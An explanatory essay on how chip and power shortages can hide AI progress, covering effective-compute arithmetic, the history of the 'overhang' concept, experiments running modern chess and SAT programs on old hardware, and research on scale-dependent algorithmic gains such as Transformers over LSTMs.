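# AI progress hidden by chip and power shortages, and what happens when the shortages end

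## How a shortage can hide progress

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on computing power, or compute, and on how efficiently its algorithms use it. Compute depends on chip factories, power stations and construction. When chips or electricity run short, researchers may still find better algorithms, chips may pile up in buildings that have no power yet, and companies may hold back models that they lack the compute to run. If the AI that the public can see hardly changes in the meantime, anyone who judges progress by it will underestimate that progress and may be surprised when the shortage ends.

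Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a large group of computers feeds the network text, images or practice problems for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers a little after each batch to improve the outputs. The finished network is called a model, and running it to answer requests or do tasks is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

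Both kinds of work use the same specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip can't perform any operations without electricity, and the industry uses the term "dark GPU" for one that its owner has bought but cannot run.

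Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that gets more capability out of the same compute, or the same capability out of less. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives two examples: the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and better filtering of training data. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain, which would make "algorithmic" something of a misnomer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3, yet does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From comparisons like this one, the author estimates a two- to fivefold improvement per year.

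### Effective compute and a two-year freeze

Effective compute puts the two inputs into one number:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year, when A = 1. If A has risen to 3, a training run today achieves what would have taken three times as much compute in the reference year.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that C normally grows fourfold a year and A threefold. E then grows 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years. If C stays flat for two years because chips or power plants do not arrive, but research continues, A still grows 9-fold, so E grows only 9-fold. When the shortage ends and C catches up to its old trend, C rises 16-fold, which takes E from 9 to 144 times its starting level.

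Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by the same factor, so a 16-fold rise in E does not make a model 16 times as capable. At the ordinary rate of 12-fold a year, E would take about 13 months to rise that much, but here the whole rise comes at once.

The same underlying progress looks different during the freeze depending on what an observer measures. Someone who tracks the size of training runs sees no growth for two years. Someone who tests each new model sees the 9-fold gain, which is a little under half the normal pace on a logarithmic scale, and may well conclude that the field has slowed for good. If the shortage is so tight that nobody trains a new flagship model, tests show no gain for two years and then the whole 144-fold gain in one release.

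The assumed growth in A matters a good deal here, and nobody knows it well. The Epoch AI essayist, who calls the evidence shoddy, has a best guess of around tenfold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table holds growth in C at fourfold a year and varies growth in A across that range.

| Yearly growth in A | E after two frozen years | E on the old trend | Share of normal growth that continues | The 16-fold jump in months of normal growth |
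|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 | 64 | 33% | 16 |
| 3× | 9 | 144 | 44% | 13 |
| 10× | 100 | 1,600 | 62% | 9 |
| 50× | 2,500 | 40,000 | 74% | 6 |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale, and the last column is 12 × log 16 ÷ log 4a, where a is the yearly growth in A.)

The jump in E is 16-fold in every row because it comes entirely from the returning hardware. When algorithms improve faster, E grows more during the freeze, so the same 16-fold jump equals fewer months of progress. A hardware shortage therefore distorts the apparent pace of progress most when hardware had been driving most of the growth in E.

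All of this depends on three assumptions, each of which could be wrong. One is that A keeps growing. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage may slow their research too. If A also stopped growing, E would stay at 1 through the freeze and reach only 16 at the end.

Another assumption is that gains found on small runs carry over to large ones. The formula uses a single value of A at every scale, which the Epoch AI essayist warns is a simplification, since the gain from some methods grows with the amount of compute. Practice also matters. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer who had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. A laboratory coming out of a freeze has had no such practice, so its first very large run may fall short of what the formula predicts.

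Finally, the example assumes that C returns to trend at once. If the return takes two more years, C must grow 16-fold a year instead of its usual fourfold, and E grows 48-fold a year instead of 12-fold. This catch-up growth is visible while it happens. If C instead resumes its old fourfold growth from the level at which it stopped, there is no jump, and E stays 16-fold below its old path permanently. The argument over whether a pause in training leads to a later jump is mainly about which of these three cases is closest to the truth.

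### What can build up during a shortage

A shortage can leave behind three kinds of stored progress, only one of which appears in the example. Each kind is released when a different missing input becomes available.

In the worked example, the stock of hidden progress consists of methods that nobody has yet run at scale. Researchers have found a better training recipe and tried it on small models, but they lack the compute for a full-sized run. No test can reveal the full-sized model's capability, because the model does not exist yet. An outsider could at best infer it from small-scale results, if the developer publishes them. Developers need more training compute to release this stock, and the gains appear only when the training run finishes.

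Hardware can also build up without running. Suppose a company owns 200,000 chips but has electricity for only 120,000. Its working C is 120,000 chips. When a new substation lets it start the other 80,000, C rises by two thirds without any new purchases. Until then, people who count chip deliveries think the company is stronger than it is, while people who test its products miss how quickly it could become stronger. The company can use the idle chips once it has the missing power, cooling or finished building, and buying more chips before then would only add to the idle stock.

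Progress can also be hidden in models that a developer has trained but not released. The developer knows what the new model can do, while everyone else judges by the older model on sale. A compute shortage can cause this when serving the new model to millions of users needs more inference compute than the developer has. If something else is holding the model back, such as unfinished safety tests, extra chips won't get it released. AI Impacts distinguishes stopping training from stopping only deployment. To the extent that laboratories learn from training, stopping only deployment leaves them free to learn how to build more powerful models. The gap between what the public sees and what the developer has can keep widening until the model is released.

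Adding together the full effects of the three stocks would count the same chips twice. An hour on a newly powered chip can go either to training a model with the new methods or to serving a model that was already finished.

### Where the word "overhang" comes from

An overhang, in the broad sense, is a stock of one input that could raise capability quickly once a missing input arrives. The idea is older than the present chip and power shortages, and in its original form hardware was plentiful and software was the missing input.

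*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument that several AI researchers had made. They expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and the software to follow within about two more, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. The weak step is from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, Sandberg (2010) observed that a billionfold rise in hardware capacity since 1970 had not brought an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps the real limit was rare insights that come one after another. Sandberg thought that ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten.

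If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as the hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough. As soon as the software works, there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning enough machines to run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. The change would therefore be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

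The idea spread through a small circle of writers. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, added that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first AIs at far more than human speed. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser then wrote a 2012 book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which the discussion site LessWrong lists as the reference for its entry on the term. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described a "computing overhang" in which AIs copy themselves across existing machines until they outnumber people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster.

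The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the idea part of a general account of how fast AI might improve. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of improvement equals the effort going in divided by "recalcitrance", Bostrom's word for how hard a system is to improve. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. A later instalment, *Superintelligence 27*, reports Bostrom's view that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang and a faster explosion, with less time to respond and a better chance for small projects that may care less about safety.

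Readers in that group objected that if hardware were cheap and useful, developers would surely have used it on their weaker systems years before human-level AI arrived. One commenter under *Superintelligence 6* thought the overhang had probably been used up already. This objection seems strong against the original worry, in which nothing stops anyone from using the spare machines. It is much weaker in a shortage. If a new training method needs ten times the available chips, its developer can't use it, however useful it would be, so the overhang remains.

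The present situation is closer to the alternative described in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference entry, where the software is ready before the hardware to run it has become cheap, and the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. Shulman and Sandberg expected a gentler transition if hardware was the limit. But that holds only if hardware grows smoothly, as chips did under Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of components on a chip. If a shortage holds supply flat for two years and supply then jumps all at once, hardware is still the limit but the transition is no longer gentle.

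Later writers have used the word in several of these senses. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before, which is a leap in A with C unchanged. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise capability if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training. This is mostly a leap in C, and the essay proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. One post that LessWrong files under the term, "Taboo 'compute overhang'", apparently objects to its use.

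### More capable models, or more copies

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two kinds of jump. In a capability jump, a new model can do things no earlier model could. In a deployment jump, an unchanged model reaches many more users or runs in many more copies. The 2010 argument was largely about deployment, with a human-level AI suddenly existing in great numbers. The two-year freeze above is about capability, because the returning compute goes into training. If the owner of the chips had put all of that compute into inference, the same model would run in sixteen times as many copies, but its test scores would stay the same.

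A deployment jump can also come much sooner than a capability jump, because loading a finished model onto newly powered chips takes far less time than a training run that occupies them for months. When a shortage ends, waiting lists and usage limits will therefore probably ease first, and more capable models will follow later if the developer has also set chips aside for training. When a company releases a model it had already finished but held back, the release looks like a capability jump from outside, although only deployment has changed within the company.

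The boundary between capability and deployment is somewhat blurry. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so more inference compute can improve the same model's answers. Many copies working on AI research could also raise A, so that extra deployment leads to extra capability after a delay.

Deployment could jump sharply because training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and needs about 8 to run. If that is roughly right, the machines that trained GPT-4 could afterwards run about 1,250 copies of it. The commenter reckons that this ratio grows with model size. A model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train, because it also needs about three times as much data, but only three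 times as much to run. A cluster nine times as big could therefore train the larger model in the same time and then run about 3,750 copies of it. A limit only on the size of training runs would not limit the chips available to run copies, and the commenter expects the mismatch between training and deployment to grow if those chips keep accumulating.

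## New programs on old computers

The worked example assumed that better algorithms would substantially improve performance on unchanged hardware during the two-year freeze. Researchers can test this assumption by running a recent program on a decades-old computer, or on a modern one slowed to the old speed. If the recent program does far better than the programs of that time, the old computer could do more than its owners got out of it.

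### Chess

Chess suits this kind of test because programs have played rated games for decades. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. In 2020 the LessWrong contributor hippke asked how small a computer could have played at Kasparov's level with later software.

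The later software was Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and had it play some 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older programs. Hippke then used benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and each speed into the year when such a processor came out.

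Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at full speed and was still roughly level with Kasparov at 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486, a desktop processor released in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By these figures, a good home computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before the Deep Blue match if Stockfish 8 had existed then.

Halving the speed lowered the rating by only 32 points at the fast end of the range, but by 309 points at the slow end, between 8.5 and 4.3 MIPS. A machine that slow can't do much with any algorithm, so better software helps it less. Hippke estimated that the gap was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. It was smaller for programs from about 2000. One reader inferred from the graph that Stockfish matched them with about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 times) less compute,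 and Hippke confirmed this.

The comments also shifted the date. A reader pointed out that processors had sped up more than memory, so MIPS might misstate an old machine's strength at chess. Hippke found benchmarks in which a modern AMD chip searches about 47 positions a second per MIPS and a 150 MHz Pentium only about 20, so the old machines would have searched about half as fast as the experiment had assumed. Hippke counted that as 18 months of hardware progress. The experiment had also given Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 486, and Hippke guessed that this made less than another year's difference.

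Together the two corrections move the date from 1994 to about 1996, and matching speeds to years adds an error of up to two years, so it is not certain that a home computer could have matched Kasparov before Deep Blue did. But Hippke also put Stockfish 8's rating at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common machine in 1997. Halving the speed lowers the rating by about 100 points in that range, so an ordinary desktop of that year should still have been a match for Kasparov.

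In reality desktop programs took much longer. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, AI Impacts found, the best program first passed the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 stood at 2,902 and Kasparov at 2,851. (The Deep Blue match does not settle the matter, since a player can win a match against a higher-rated opponent.)

The gap between old and new programs looks larger or smaller depending on the level of play at which it is measured. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a two-part test. The first part keeps the old program on its own hardware and finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures how much software has improved at the task the old program was designed for. The second part keeps the new program on its own hardware and finds how much compute the old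 program would need to win. The second gap will usually be larger, because it includes everything programmers did to exploit bigger computers.

According to a later reading of Hippke's graphs, the relative importance of software and hardware in computer chess depends on the level of play. To win the 1995 computer championship, as Fritz did, an entrant would have needed about 50 times less compute with modern software, or far more than 1,000 times less money with modern hardware. At the 2015 level of play, software looks much more important, because the old algorithms barely scale that far.

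*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) ran the reverse test, first matching Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match gave little indication of how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, while a good desktop had become about eight times faster over the same years. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. In rating points, Hippke credited software with 50 to 70% of the gain. All the games were 30 seconds or less, and software's share may differ in slower play.

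### Logic problems

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, or to show that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three recent SAT solvers on an actual 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 machine with a Xeon processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. For comparison, they also ran every solver on the machine of its own era.

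| Solver | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old PC solved an average of 94 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 80. If a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in a group solves it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

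The last two rows also help show what a hardware freeze would have done. Old solvers on the old PC together solved 87 problems, and new solvers on the new machine solved 198, a gain of 111. New software alone adds 37, and so does new hardware alone. At least 37 more need both, and the number is higher if either one alone is enough for some problems. So about a third of the gain was available on the 1999 PC, although a count of solved problems is a crude measure, since the problems solved later are presumably harder.

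MapleSat19 had won the 2019 competition, yet on the 1999 PC it solved only four more problems than Grasp, a solver 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected, among other things, that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it strongly to modern hardware.

The choice of problems and machines also affects the results. Some recent competition problems are so large that Fichte and colleagues saw no way to run them on old hardware. Leaving them out probably makes the 1999 PC look better than it otherwise would. The PC also had to be new enough to run a 2019 operating system. The team warns that other problems or solvers could give different results.

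### Image classification

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation it took to train neural networks to a fixed accuracy. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a standard test, AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

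Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training photographs, at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, which needed the least computation of any network in 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or about 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per photograph. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law at its original rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

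The exact figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Not every better network saved compute. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level.

Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure may strongly understate the progress. The count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. They give Go as an example. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody would do that, so the measurements leave out savings of this kind. If researchers found a method like AlphaGo's during a chip shortage, a chart of the falling compute needed for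 old abilities would miss it as well.

Hernandez and Brown also found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the measured gain from algorithms was 25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 20% of the growth in effective compute. If new abilities add another factor of 100 to the gain from algorithms, which they consider possible, that share rises to 38%. In either case, a hardware freeze in those years would have removed most of the growth, even if algorithms had kept improving at the same pace.

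### The problem of hindsight

In all three fields, the later software came out of years of work on newer machines. If developers needed those machines to discover it, the old hardware was not enough to achieve the same progress, even though it can run the software.

Stockfish is a good example of this worry. Its developers keep a change only if the new version does better than the old one over tens of thousands of games played on volunteers' computers. By April 2015 volunteers had supplied more than 250 years of processor time, enough for 165 million games at about 48 seconds each. When the Stockfish team announced version 8, it turned down gifts of money and asked supporters to donate processor time instead.

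A company in 1994 could have played as many games by running 250 desktops for a year, since a 48-second game takes 48 seconds on any computer. But the play would have been much shallower, because each core of a good 2013 desktop examines something like 400 times as many positions a second as a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995. Games of equal depth would have taken around 100,000 computer-years, far beyond what even a large company could have managed. Whether 250 computer-years would have been enough depends on how many of Stockfish's improvements would have shown up in shallow games, and we can't tell that from the experiments.

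Some parts of a modern chess program depend on modern hardware. Christiano wanted to exclude endgame tables, which list the best play in every position with few pieces, and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more compute than the old program's developers could have obtained. Hippke's reverse test left out the tables, the largest version of which now fills 140 terabytes. But as a commenter on Christiano's post noted, Stockfish has used a neural network to judge positions since version 12. Some of Stockfish 13's 32-fold advantage therefore comes from the compute used to train that network.

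The history of SAT solvers suggests the opposite. The biggest step in the field was clause learning, in which a solver records why an attempt failed so it doesn't repeat the mistake. The solver Grasp used it in 1996, and it became the dominant method in the late 1990s. Researchers found the main idea on machines no better than the 1999 PC, so later hardware could have helped only with the refinements.

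Image classification falls somewhere in between. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs. The 44-fold figure covers only the final training run, not the search. Without EfficientNet the gain is still 25-fold, but people needed trial runs to develop the earlier networks too.

Even if a programmer could have written Stockfish 8 with the computers of 1994, nobody had. The hidden methods in the first section were ones that researchers had already found but lacked the computing power to run at full size. In 1994 the method still had to be discovered, so closing the gap required more research. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, and only one notable jump, of four years, in 2008. Chess programmers competed for titles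 and sales, so if one of them had held a ten-year lead, it would probably have shown in the ratings.

The size of a retrospective gap also depends on when it is measured. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on current hardware. If part of that gain carries over to slow machines, repeating the experiment with Stockfish 11 would show a larger gap for the same 486. A gap that grows with later software can't be a measure of the stock that existed in 1994.

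A fairer measurement would count only methods that people knew at the time. The SAT results allow a rough version: solvers from 1996 to 2003 solved 87 problems on the 1999 PC, and the measurement would exclude the 37 more that later solvers solved. Even a rough version is hard to produce for neural networks. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a lot of compute, but gave up because no one can observe that. The closest substitute they could think of was to give the problems to clever physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning and had no access to its results. This would be very expensive.

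AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good precedent, which would be a technology whose equivalent of training compute grew for years until something outside the field stopped it. Chess and SAT don't qualify because their hardware never stopped improving. The chess and SAT experiments are decent evidence that better software can get much more out of fixed hardware, but they can't show how a method that researchers have tried only on small machines will perform on large ones.

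## Training methods whose gains appear only at large scale

During a shortage, researchers test most new methods on small models because they don't have enough compute to train large ones. These tests are a good guide if a method saves the same share of compute at every size. But some methods save little or no compute in small runs and a lot in large ones, so a laboratory that tests one during a shortage may well drop it.

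Researchers measure these savings with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute a new method needs to match it. If the old method needs 6 × 10^15 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^15, the gain is 3. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain grows with the size of the training run, and scale-independent if its gain is the same at every size.

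### Two curves with different slopes

Most of this research judges a model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. As compute grows, loss falls along a curve of the form

L = L₀ + k × C^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The number k sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. Give the old method the values k₁ and b₁ and the new one k₂ and b₂. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain G when the new method uses compute C:

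G = (k₁ / k₂)^(1/b₁) × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the two curves are equally steep, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with C.

The main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each word directly with the others and can process a whole passage at once during training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found a steepness of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer similar to the 2017 original. The exponent on C is therefore 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5.

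| Compute used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.4 |
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 130 |
| 10^21 | 600 |
| 10^23 | 2,700 |

(These values follow from the rounded published fits, with k at 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the Transformer. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so only the first two rows lie within the tested range.)

At 10^13 FLOP, the transformer looks like only a minor improvement over the LSTM. At slightly smaller scales, the LSTM would do better.

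### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of published language models and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, wanted to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The MIT team first ran ablation experiments, replacing one part of a modern Transformer with its predecessor and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The model had only 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a sensible range reduced it by a factor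 of 1.87. Three well-known schedules for how strongly each batch of text changes the model came within 5% of one another.

These gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a gain of about 3.5-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T.

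The modern Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Other studies suggest further gains of threefold from better data, 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces, and twofold from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each word through only a few parts of the network. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which is short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 290.

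To look for the rest, the team ran scaling experiments with Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Years of refinements had barely changed the slope of the Transformer's scaling curve, which was 0.089 for the older version and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter.

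The other scale-dependent change is Chinchilla rebalancing. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with 100 times as much compute train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at similar rates. They estimated that a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model about 8 times as large on about 12 times as much text.

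Following the older rule does little harm in small runs, but the imbalance grows with each increase in compute. The MIT team's formula gives the newer rule a gain of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The team calculated these gains rather than measuring them in experiments, and assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the compute frontier of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers that still followed Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7-fold, and all the scale-independent changes together give 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, and the Transformer alone for 72%. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic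 Progress in AI* puts the scale-dependent share at 91% for the larger runs of 2025. The total is less settled than the shares, since the paper's abstract still gives 6,930-fold.

The estimate of 22,000 by Ho and colleagues is still about 6.5 times as large as 3,360. Better data or many small untested improvements might explain the difference, but the 22,000 may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues note that Whitfill (2025) argued it could be inflated about tenfold, which can happen if the developers with better algorithms in a given year tend to use less compute. Correcting for that much inflation would more than eliminate the difference.

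### A rate that depends on the starting point

The formula in the first section, E = C × A, treats compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate inputs, but scale-dependent methods make them much harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, efficiency doesn't rise at all if the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant twofold.

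Both figures describe the same models. When the reference is an LSTM, A rises because C rises, although nobody has invented anything since the first model in the series. If C stops growing, this part of the growth in A stops too.

In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compared two calculations of efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025, both based on an earlier version of the MIT figures. For models that used the growing amounts of compute available, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. For a model held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be much slower in a period without an invention of that size.

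### Tests of individual methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some months before the MIT paper. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little, or even does harm, at low compute.

They first estimated gains from published results. The largest all came from methods they classed as compute-dependent: 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which saves work by comparing each word with only some of the earlier words. Among the compute-independent methods, layer normalisation, which steadies training, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, each gave about 1.7 times. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the comparisons between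 words on a GPU, saves time but does not reduce the number of operations.

Sanderson and colleagues then added some of these methods to two sizes of a scaled-down GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's loss.

| Method | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
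|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| All three independent methods | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

(A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient.)

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues say this fits their prediction. They conclude that progress could continue if compute were frozen, but the largest gains would be harder to get.

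The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Sanderson and colleagues tested only two compute-dependent methods, and neither clearly improved training at either size. They did not compare the Transformer with an older design, and they left out mixture of experts because it did not suit such small models, so the experiment did not cover the methods with the largest estimated gains. One of the two methods they did test, multi-query attention, was an odd choice because its purpose is to save memory when a trained model generates text. They put its training gain at about 1, so even a perfect test could not have shown a large benefit from scale.

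Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version. By the team's definition, their gains should therefore be at least 1, but the reported values are 0.93 and 0.96. The combined gain from the methods labeled compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would help very little in a large model, contrary to their label. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the training runs stopped well before the models had finished learning.

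In the newsletter essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all the gains so far. That figure comes from reading earlier papers, not from the tests, and Josephson lists the lack of experiments at several scales among the work's limitations.

A method that pays off most at large scale can still outperform the alternatives in a small run. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the original Transformers of 2017 took only 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and they already beat all other systems at translation. The next section therefore treats separately how much compute researchers need to discover such methods.

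### How far the curves can be trusted

The LSTM's curve is based on runs below 10^17 FLOP, but the MIT team extends it to about 10^22 FLOP and beyond. The Epoch AI essayist calls this heroic extrapolation and points out that the way gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales. Forethought estimates that today's largest runs use about 10^26 FLOP, a billion times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the experiments.

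Small errors in the slope matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in steepness between the two designs by a quarter, or about 0.006. With the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error in the fitted slopes is at most 0.001, but the team expects the choice of training settings to cause more error. This is a particular concern for LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The team also tried LSTMs with two layers instead of one, but these did worse at every size.

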